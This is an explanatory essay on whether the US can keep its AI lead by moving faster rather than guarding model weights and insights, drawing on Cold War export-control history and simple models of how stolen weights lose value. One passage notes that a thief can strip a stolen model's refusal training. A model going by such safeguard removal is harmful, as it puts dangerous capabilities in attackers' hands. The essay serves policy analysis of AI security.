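# Speed as a strategy for keeping a lead in AI, and its conflict with security

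## What is a lead in AI, and how can it be kept?

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American laboratories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are among the leading Chinese ones. The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of economic and military power. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, supply the hardware and need government permission to export the best of it. Some researchers build the models, while others at outside institutes try to measure the gap between the two countries.

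American companies lead in AI, and much American policy is about how to keep that lead. One school of thought is that the US should invent and adopt AI faster than others can copy it, so that whatever they take is soon out of date. Critics answer that fast progress and wide release also put dangerous capabilities into many more hands, and they would accept slower progress in return for better security. Both sides often use the same few terms loosely.

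### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose this status as better ones appear, and last year's frontier models are now ordinary.

At the end of its work, a laboratory owns a file of numbers called the model weights. Developers train a model, which is a network loosely inspired by the brain, by showing it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the strength of its connections after each mistake. The weights record those strengths. They fill terabytes for a frontier model, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that examined how laboratories might guard them. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

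In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Ben Buchanan listed data, algorithms and computing power as the three ingredients of AI. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) adds skilled people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* adds electricity and argues that a country short of any one ingredient can't make full use of the rest.

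Computing power, usually called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips. The first round of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

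Algorithmic insights are know-how about training and running models that gets more capability from the same compute. They include network designs, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a finished model with less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, cites an estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Together, these trends raise "effective" compute at the frontier about fifteenfold a year, so a laboratory six months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute.

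### What a follower can copy, buy or only build

Weights are the easiest thing to use once stolen, because the thief doesn't have to collect the data, develop the insights or pay for training. According to RAND, the thief needs only chips to run the model and the network's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand word fragments, but that estimate predates models that "reason" at length before answering and use far more compute each time. A thief with few chips could run a frontier model, but not many copies of it.

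A laboratory can also give the file away by releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.AI and the safety group Concordia AI, stresses that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall an open one.

Insights spread more easily than weights, and some of the most important fit into a few sentences that an engineer could let slip at a party. A stolen insight also improves every model the thief builds afterwards, while a stolen weight file provides only one finished model. But only thieves with the compute, data and engineers to build models can use an insight themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without these could still sell it to someone who has them.

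Another route, distillation, requires no break-in. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation can't push the frontier forward, since it needs a teacher that is already there, but it works even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the developer needs only its answers.

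Other ingredients are for sale. Laboratories scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so it seldom stays exclusive for long. They also hire each other's staff, and buy chips or rent them from cloud companies. Governments have the most influence over chips, because chips can't be downloaded. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute with oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated in few places and therefore controllable. Sceptics object that compute is one input among several, or that controlling it is futile because it is a global commodity and efficiency keeps improving. The threefold annual gain in efficiency supports the second objection, though a rival with more chips benefits from that gain too.

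A lead in AI also depends on things a country has to build for itself, such as power stations, data centres and factories, and on experience in running them. China is strong here. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and that about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. It uses the second figure to argue against the claim that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation. That is a fair point about China's capacity, but it doesn't settle how much a particular Chinese model relied on American ones.

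### How long is a lead?

People usually state a lead in months, and the number can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and observes that most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast.

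Suppose the leader now scores 120 on a test of general ability and the follower scores 108. The leader has been gaining two points a month, so it passed 108 six months ago, and the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower gains only one point a month, so it needs twelve months to reach 120, and the forward-looking gap is twelve months. If the follower speeds up to three points a month, the backward-looking gap is still six months, but the forward-looking gap shrinks to four. If both improve at the same steady pace, the two gaps are equal.

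The forward-looking gap also predicts the backward-looking one. When the slow follower scores 120, the leader will have passed that mark twelve months earlier. So in the first version of the example, the lead is about to double, and stating it the usual way, as "six months", would hide this.

Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of a lead also differ in real cases. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi-K3 model in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was about five months behind the American frontier looking back, but forecast that Chinese laboratories would need about nine to eleven months from the release of Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview to match that model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, puts the average backward-looking gap since 2023 at seven months.

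Any estimate of a lead in months has limitations. Laboratories release models weeks or months apart, so analysts have to decide how to estimate progress between releases. A model can match the frontier in programming but trail it in mathematics. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the public record understates how far ahead they are. Finally, a gap in months doesn't account for quantity. Two countries with equally good models are in different positions if one has the chips to run ten times as many copies.

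It also leaves out use. Adoption is the use of AI across a country's firms, government and armed forces. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new holders, whether or not the first holder wants it. Some writers, including Sullivan (2026) in *The Tech High Ground*, say "diffusion" when they mean adoption at home. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, argues that being first to invent something isn't enough if others deploy it faster, and that China has concentrated on deployment while Americans watched the race to invent.

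### Three ways to stay ahead

In an opinion piece for The Hill, *Winning the great race on technology* (2023), Anja Manuel, who directs the Aspen Security Forum, wrote that you can win a race by hobbling your opponent or by running faster. She thought Washington had put most of its energy into hobbling and that this was reaching its limits. A third possibility is to guard what you already have.

Running faster means inventing and adopting AI faster than the rival. It calls for research funding, visas for foreign engineers, quick permits for data centres and early release of new models. Williams (2025), in *The Washington Quarterly*, treats nationwide adoption as a central part of this strategy, starting with government offices.

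Guarding a lead means keeping model weights and insights secret and secure. For weights, RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Insights are harder to protect because they are in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalizing them so that few employees know the whole recipe.

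The main ways to slow the rival are to refuse to sell it certain goods, above all advanced chips, and to restrict investment in its technology companies. Sullivan calls his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on only the most sensitive technologies. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, concludes that export controls can delay a technology's spread but may not contain it permanently.

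Guarding a lead and slowing a competitor can overlap. An export ban on chips both keeps an asset at home and denies it to a competitor, and Sullivan classes it as protection. Few writers choose just one method. Williams wants Americans to move faster and also to use export controls. *Speed Up America, Slow Down China, or Both?* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues for both and warns that the United States will otherwise probably lose the race in strategic industries.

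The methods of keeping a lead are hard to combine because they interfere with one another. Open weights, for example, speed up progress, according to Tse and colleagues, because outside developers can build on a finished model with less money and compute, and researchers can inspect it and build on one another's work. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission written to inform American policy, describes a similar effect in industry, where open models let Chinese factories and logistics networks deploy AI cheaply and collect real-world data. Selling a closed model widely also helps its developer, because the revenue pays for the next training run. But both approaches also help a follower, which can download the open model, or buy access to the closed one and train its own model on the answers.

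Secrecy blocks those routes, but it also slows a laboratory's own researchers. At the strictest levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers work in isolated facilities under government-style vetting, with limits on travel and on whom they talk to. Protecting insights reduces productivity more than protecting weights does, because a laboratory can lock up a file without restricting everyone's conversations.

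Chip controls cost the seller revenue, and critics contend that they pushed China into building its own chip industry. Sullivan replies that Beijing had already made this a top priority and was spending heavily on it before the controls existed. His reply answers the question of Beijing's motive, but it leaves open whether losing access to foreign chips made Chinese firms better customers for domestic ones.

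### Two meanings of "security"

Arguments about speed and security often confuse two meanings of "security". One is protecting AI from theft and tampering, whether by hackers, spies or careless employees. The other is protecting the public from what AI can do, such as helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the first "security" and the second "safety", but politicians and commentators tend to say "security" for both.

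Protecting a model's weights is different from preventing the model from causing harm. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that helps criminals write malicious software. An open-weight model leaves nothing to steal, so RAND sees no value in securing individual copies once a model is public. The model could still be dangerous, depending on what it can do.

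Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The owner also loses control over who uses the model and for what. Releasing the weights openly has the same two effects, so Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed ones.

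In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, which are a danger to the public's security. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that the Trump administration was still debating how to release two new Anthropic models at the time, while GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open model, was drawing praise in Silicon Valley for matching models such as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks as an agent.

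The participants in the dispute over such Chinese models are arguing about different questions. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a reported White House proposal to ban the models outright to shield American firms from competition. Anthropic opposes the ban and asks instead for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, wherever it was built. Most of the rest of the industry wants distillation left unrestricted and sees openness as the way to make AI safe.

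## Where does the idea of staying ahead by running faster come from?

Long before AI, Americans argued over speed and secrecy in technologies such as jet engines, machine tools and computer chips. The Soviet Union and its allies had bigger armies than the West, so the United States set out to field better weapons rather than more of them. In *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called this a "run faster" strategy. It required heavy spending on research and gave Washington a reason to keep Western technology away from Moscow. People soon disagreed about whether the secrecy helped or hindered the research.

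### What CoCom stopped and what it didn't

In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Most of NATO and Japan joined. Delegates met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, known as "dual-use" goods, that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. The members never signed a treaty, because some governments preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

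The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, while members kept to a narrow embargo. In the 1970s, relations with Moscow warmed and discipline slipped. Members could request an exception for an item that had lost its military importance or was unlikely to end up in military use, and these requests grew to thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

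The Soviets also stole a great deal of Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were hunting for it, roughly sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A CIA deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. Some firms sold willingly, including Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, which supplied computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to help make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

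It is hard to say how much all this reduced the Western lead, because estimates of the lead differ too widely for any one of them to deserve much trust. Using documents from a defector, the Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1978 Maurice Mountain, the head of the Pentagon's export control effort, had put the electronics lead to which controls contributed at only two to five years. A National Academies panel put the West's overall advantage at five to ten years in 1987, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

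The Soviets obtained much of the foreign technology they wanted and still trailed. Lind and Mastanduno think the main reason was that the Soviet economy was bad at absorbing this technology and spreading it from one factory to another. They cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that copying itself kept the Soviets behind, because by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. Staff at some plants never learned to run them without help. At one chemical works, the managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands, which way to turn the valve and how many times.

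A paper from the Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research group, gives export controls much more of the credit, ranking them beside NATO as a reason the West won the Cold War. Its evidence is that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society that resembled America in the early 1950s, but central planning would explain that equally well. Controls probably did delay the Soviets, but the West was also innovating quickly throughout, so it is hard to tell from the Cold War how well either method works alone.

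### The Bucy report: know-how and lead time

By the mid-1970s the Pentagon suspected that export controls were aimed at the wrong things. It asked a task force of officials and executives, led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, to investigate. The result was the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. The task force had subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state subcommittee.

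The task force's main conclusion was that design and manufacturing know-how matters far more than products. A customer who learns from the seller how to make computers, instead of just buying one, can make as many as they like, improve them, and apply the skill to other things, and the seller can never take that knowledge back. The members ranked 17 ways technology passes between organisations. Building a complete factory for the customer, licences that include extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest, while trade exhibits and plain product sales ranked lowest. The subcommittees also found that taking a product apart to learn how to make it, known as reverse engineering, rarely revealed current manufacturing methods.

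They therefore wanted to free most products from control, shorten CoCom's list drastically, and use the time saved to scrutinise the few deals that involved teaching. They would have kept controls on "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Many members worked for companies that sold products abroad, so the advice partly suited them. But they also recommended tighter limits on licences and joint ventures, which those companies sold too.

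Bucy's task force called technological lead time extremely "perishable". The leader has to work out every improvement unaided, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up the leader's methods as they become common knowledge. So when both countries are making small, steady improvements to the same technology, the gap narrows regardless of export rules.

In that situation an export official should ask how soon the buyer would get there anyway. A sale gives away the time a Soviet factory would have needed to master the technique by itself, which might be one year or ten. The task force was strictest about breakthroughs, which put a country on a higher track, and wanted to deny their key elements to the Soviets outright. Breakthroughs are easier to guard because few people understand them at first, and those people know they are valuable.

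On this account, controls can delay a follower but can't create a new lead. The task force agreed, calling vigorous research and development "equally important". Later advocates of speed accept that point but tend to leave out another of the task force's conclusions, that export controls slow the flow of technology most effectively where the technology is changing fast. Bucy's group thought protection was still worthwhile when progress was rapid, and that the newest know-how was the most worth protecting.

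This was awkward to put into practice. The Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies covering fifteen broad areas, from sensors to software. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the change of focus broadened the controls, because civilian and military factories use the same know-how. Bucy's group had asked for a short list, and the result was nearly the opposite. In 1987 the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* called the Bucy criteria theoretically sound but not always useful in practice, though the panel gave up trying to devise something better.

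A review in Phenomenal World of *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, adds a more self-interested motive. The Pentagon had lost much of its budget after Vietnam, and it had never had real authority over the trade in goods like chips. Controls on know-how would have given it some of that authority. This is a reason to read the report's call for a bigger Pentagon role with care, but it doesn't affect the argument about lead time.

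### Secrecy or accomplishment

Universities worried that controls on know-how would reach into their laboratories. In 1982 the National Academies asked a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell, to study the question. The Federation of American Scientists (2012), which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, quotes the passage that gave the debate its terms. The panel wrote that people who wanted stricter controls were proposing "security through secrecy", but it thought that "security by accomplishment may have more to offer as a general national strategy." It reasoned that America's long-term security depended on its scientific and economic vitality, which needed a research effort that openness helps to sustain.

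The panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific publication. Much of the argument depends on that finding, because openness is worthwhile only if little technology leaks through it.

President Reagan cited the Corson report when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), states that federally funded fundamental research should by default stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If an agency thinks a project needs secrecy, it should classify the project, preferably before awarding the grant. Otherwise, it should leave the project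 unrestricted.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as clear guidance after a dispute that had run since the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and pointed to a loophole. The directive ends with an exception for restrictions imposed by statute, which include those in export control law.

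Corson's and Bucy's advice fits together fairly well, although they look like opponents. Bucy's task force had also found that applied research mattered much less to a rival than detailed knowledge of how to make things. The directive draws a similar line by excluding proprietary research, industrial development, design and production from its definition of fundamental research. The combined approach is to publish the science and protect manufacturing knowledge. The 1987 panel joined the two aims in a "dual policy" of promoting innovation at home while impeding the flow of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc.

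That panel also collected evidence on what the second half cost. Companies lost sales while they waited for licences, and foreign customers who feared delays or trouble getting spare parts bought elsewhere. Congress had told the Commerce Department to free goods that the Soviets could get from other countries anyway, which was known as foreign availability. In four years the responsible office assessed 20 cases and found foreign availability in three, partly because the Pentagon had gained an effective veto.

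*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites the panel's estimate that the system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year, and argues that it hurt most at the cutting edge, where American products were strongest. Pentagon studies, also in the *Los Angeles Times* report, estimated that without controls the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep pace with the Soviets. These sums measure different things, and an exporter who loses a sale doesn't lose the whole price. The Pentagon's estimates also came from the department that most wanted strict controls.

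### The Run Faster coalition and the Control Hawks

CoCom lost its purpose with the fall of the Soviet Union, and its members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, names no target country and lets each member make its own decisions on export licences. The main debate in Washington shifted to China, which was a growing market and a possible future rival.

The political scientist Hugo Meijer reconstructed that argument from 199 interviews and declassified documents in *Trading with the Enemy* (2016). He describes a Run Faster coalition opposed by Control Hawks. According to Scott Kastner's review of the book in *The China Quarterly* (2016), the Run Faster coalition grew out of an older pro-trade lobby of businesses and their allies in government. Its new members were officials and analysts who thought strict controls were bad for national security itself. The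 hawks were mostly in Congress, with some support from think tanks and from former and career Pentagon officials.

The Run Faster coalition first argued that, as CoCom weakened, other countries would sell China what America refused to, so strict American controls mainly shifted sales to those countries. Its second argument was that controls could weaken the military. The armed forces increasingly relied on commercial technology, and commercial firms funded their research from sales, so controls that damaged those firms would eventually damage the military. The coalition therefore thought it was worth letting some technology reach China to have an industry that could stay ahead of its competitors.

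Hawks replied that the West should have kept the old system going after the Cold War, which would have made foreign availability less of a problem. Some said controls had widened the gap in military technology throughout the Reagan years, but the Pentagon's own figures suggest that the gap in microelectronics narrowed, at least until the mid-1980s. The hawks had a stronger case when they talked about what particular machines, most often computers, could do.

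The US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s it treated anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, but by the end of the decade the average desktop PC was faster than that. The Clinton administration loosened the export limits in 1996, when exporters had to keep special records for computers starting at 2,000 MTOPS, and it had to adjust the limits again as chips improved. In *High Performance Computer Export Policy* (1999), William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce in charge, defended the latest changes to Congress as a response to rapid technical progress.

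A buyer who couldn't get one large machine could also get around any limit by linking many small ones, though that took skill and suited some calculations better than others. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

In 1997 it came out that American supercomputers had gone to military-related sites in Russia and China without any government review. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee recalled his shock and noted that such machines can help improve nuclear weapons. Senator Fred Thompson, opening a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, called fast computers "the king of dual-use technologies". Congress made the administration wait six months before a higher export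 limit took effect. Industry complained that this was far too long for a product that changed so quickly.

A limit fixed in MTOPS was bound to cover office computers eventually, so raising it was sensible. But that doesn't show that the fastest machines of the day, which were the ones that worried the hawks, were impossible to control.

Meijer concluded that America could no longer contain China technologically as it had contained the Soviet Union. In *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (2016), his summary of the book, he calls this the "hopelessness of containment" and attributes it to weaker international controls, the global spread of commercial technology, China's growing abilities and pressure from American business. He also quotes *Task Force on Globalization and Security* (1999), a report from the Defense Science Board, which had earlier sponsored Bucy's report. According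 to the 1999 report, if everyone could buy the same technology, it would be a "direct challenge" to the assumption that the United States has far better access to advanced technology than its adversaries.

Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both tried to reform the export system. The American Security Project's *US Export Controls Consensus and Risk* (2010) attributes their failure to quarrels between agencies, bureaucratic inertia and opposition in Congress. The Obama administration tried again with an unusual ally, Robert Gates, whom Bush had appointed defense secretary and Obama had kept on. Karen Alter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, an essay on Meijer's book and on Daniels and Krige's, thinks Gates made the difference. People had argued for loosening controls since the 1960s, she writes, but hawks in Congress found it hard to resist a defense secretary who publicly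 attacked excessive control.

Alter, a political scientist at Northwestern University, also objects that Meijer makes the pro-trade side sound as if it put profits before security, which is how its opponents liked to describe it. Many people who wanted more trade with the Soviet bloc in the 1960s and 1970s believed it was the better security policy. Reagan took the same view of trade with China when he relaxed controls on it, because he saw China as a counterweight to Moscow. According to the Phenomenal World review, the value of approved export licences to China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, at the height of a military rivalry with the Soviet Union.

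Alter seems right that the coalition of the 1990s repackaged a security argument that was already decades old, and the Corson panel's wording from 1982 supports her. She also notes that Meijer did his research while the Commerce, State and Defense departments all publicly favoured reform, an agreement that turned out to be an exception. The hawks' view survived and shaped the chip controls that Washington imposed on China from 2022.

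### When running faster worked

Speed worked most clearly against the Soviet Union, and its success depended on how slowly the Soviets could use the technology they took. Their spies could get a chip design in months, but building a working factory around it took years, and by then the design was old. Western firms meanwhile sold new products to civilian customers and passed the improvements on to the armed forces. Speed would have helped much less against a rival that learned quickly. Lind and Mastanduno think China is such a rival, because its firms absorb the restricted technology they obtain and innovate with it.

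The 1987 panel wanted faster military procurement as well as faster research, since a lead in the laboratory does little for soldiers still using old equipment. The United States never relied on speed alone in these decades. Even in the 1990s, Clinton officials described running faster as something to do alongside export controls.

The case for speed was strongest where export controls had already failed, as with desktop computers. Refusing to sell them to China protected nothing because China could buy them from several other countries, so the only way to stay ahead was to make better ones. The argument is weaker for a technology that few people understand and only one country can supply, which is the kind Bucy's task force wanted to control strictly.

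A stolen AI model takes much less work to use than stolen hardware did in that period. Copying a stolen jet engine took a factory, suppliers and people with years of practice. Running stolen model weights takes only chips, so the years of failed imitation that kept Soviet industry behind would hold back, at most, a thief who wanted to build the next model.

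## Why would fast progress make a stolen advance lose its value?

The obsolescence argument is the claim that fast progress makes stolen or copied technology outdated before it does much harm. A thief can quickly start using stolen model weights, so anyone who relies on speed to protect a lead in AI has to assume that the frontier moves fast enough to make even a working copy outdated.

The strongest form of the argument is that leading laboratories release better models every few weeks or months, so by the time a thief has broken in, copied a model and set it up, the owner has a better one or is close to it. Customers pay most for the best model, and an army wants a better one than its enemy has, so the second-best model is worth much less than the best. The owner also knows how to build the next model, while the thief has only a finished file. On this view, strict security would slow the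 owner's researchers to protect a model that will soon be outdated, and the owner would do better to put that effort into the next one.

### How speed changes the size of a lead

Suppose the leader's capability on some measure doubles every d months, and the follower has today what the leader had T months ago. The leader's capability has doubled T/d times in those T months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(T/d).

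METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that fits this formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

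Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months between leader and follower. If capability doubles every seven months, that gap puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.9. The best public models in the November report could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Models seven months behind would manage tasks of about seven hours if capability doubles every 3.6 months, compared with 13 or 14 hours if it doubles every seven.

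The follower is seven months behind in both cases. Speed widens the gap in capability but does not by itself lengthen the gap in months, because a follower that retraces the leader's path seven months late will also speed up seven months late. The gap in months grows only if the follower fails to speed up. If the leader switches from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6 while the follower still doubles every seven, the gap grows from seven months to a little over nine after a year.

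The factor of 3.9 also depends on which tasks are measured. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside the laboratories is much messier, and that the length of task AI can handle there is shorter and growing more slowly.

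OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the fast growth but not the 27-hour time horizon. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so their time horizon on that work was a few hours at best. In both March and October, doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. Between those months, success at a given length rose by about 22 points, or roughly two doublings in seven months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam finds slower growth in the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. So a factor near 3.9 may be right for work where someone can check the result and try again, but too high for work that has to be right the first time.

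### How a stolen copy ages

The obsolescence argument relies on a stolen model falling behind as the leader keeps improving. A follower seven months behind that steals the leader's newest model catches up immediately, but if it makes no improvements itself, it then falls another month behind every month. When the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's newest model is twice as good as the copy within four months.

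But the thief will also compare the copy with what it could have built itself. As long as the thief's own models stay seven months behind, the copy is better than anything else it has for seven months, whether progress is fast or slow. Fast progress makes the copy more valuable during those months, because on the day of the theft it is 3.9 times as capable as the thief's own best model, compared with twice as capable when progress is slow. This arithmetic supports the 1976 conclusion of Bucy's task force that the newest know-how in a fast-moving field was the most worth protecting.

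Repeated thefts are worse for the leader. If the thief takes a new copy every k months and adds nothing, its gap grows from zero to k months between thefts, so it averages about k/2. Thefts every three months would keep the average gap at a month and a half. If the thief needs two months to get each copy running, the average rises to three and a half months, which is still half the original gap. Faster progress by the leader doesn't change these averages, because each theft resets the gap no matter how far the leader has moved.

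As far as is publicly known, these examples are hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

### What the argument takes for granted

A stolen advance loses its value quickly only if what matters is who is ahead and thefts are rare. The thief must also be unable to use the copy to speed up its own research, and the leader's pace must come from things that don't leak.

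In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez asks Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND and worked on its study of weight security, whether stolen weights lose value because the next generation of models soon surpasses them. Nevo replies that it depends on what the attacker wants. He says obsolescence matters if the worry is which country will have the best models for its economy, although even then a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. It matters very little if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, since the stolen model is no less dangerous when the company has a better one a few months later.

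Nevo's "years" and the seven-month lead apply to different thieves. A country already close to the frontier gains a few months. A criminal group or a small state that could never have trained such a model gains far more, and probably doesn't care about being first.

A copy also saves the thief the cost of training. Better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of matching any given model to about a quarter each year, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). At that rate, a model that took $500 million of computing to train would still cost about $220 million to match after seven months and $125 million after a year. The paper describes a possible future in which training compute levels off, so the value of stealing weights stops growing. Models would also do more of their work when people use them, leaving the thief to pay high running costs. That shift has largely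 happened with reasoning models, but training costs are still rising, so each new model is worth more to steal than the last.

Selling access to a stolen model would probably be a poor business. In a quick blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a state like Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also doubts that other governments would pay much for the weights if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. In these cases obsolescence does protect the leader, but good free alternatives contribute as much to that protection as the leader's own progress.

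Thefts are rare only if laboratories notice them and shut the thief out. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get just one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised if there were many. Intruders can also stay hidden. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence slipped malicious code into a software update, and Nevo says they had undetected access to government and company networks for about 14 months. At the current rate, a model stolen once would be nearly four doublings behind after 14 months, a factor of about 15, but a spy with that kind of access to a laboratory could take each new model as its researchers finished it. Nevo adds that machine-learning software is unusually insecure, partly because the industry is in such a hurry, so the pace that makes a stolen model outdated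 may also make the next theft easier.

The assumption about research looks shakiest, because AI now does part of the work of building better AI. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra compute as the cause.

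If that is right, a thief who copies such a model also copies much of what makes its owner fast. Suppose a follower works at the leader's old pace while the leader works at double that. On a simple reading of METR's estimate, a stolen model that helped the follower as much as it helps the leader would raise the follower's pace to about 1.8 times the old one, and the leader would lose most of its advantage in speed. Banerjee also thinks the most valuable models to steal are those the owner uses internally but hasn't released. Anthropic had three such models that were better than any the public had seen. The company plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

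Compute and people would both limit the thief. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000, so a thief with few chips couldn't give its own staff the same help. OpenAI says people are also still central to the research. When it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. That is a large benefit, but it would leave a weak laboratory some way behind a strong one.

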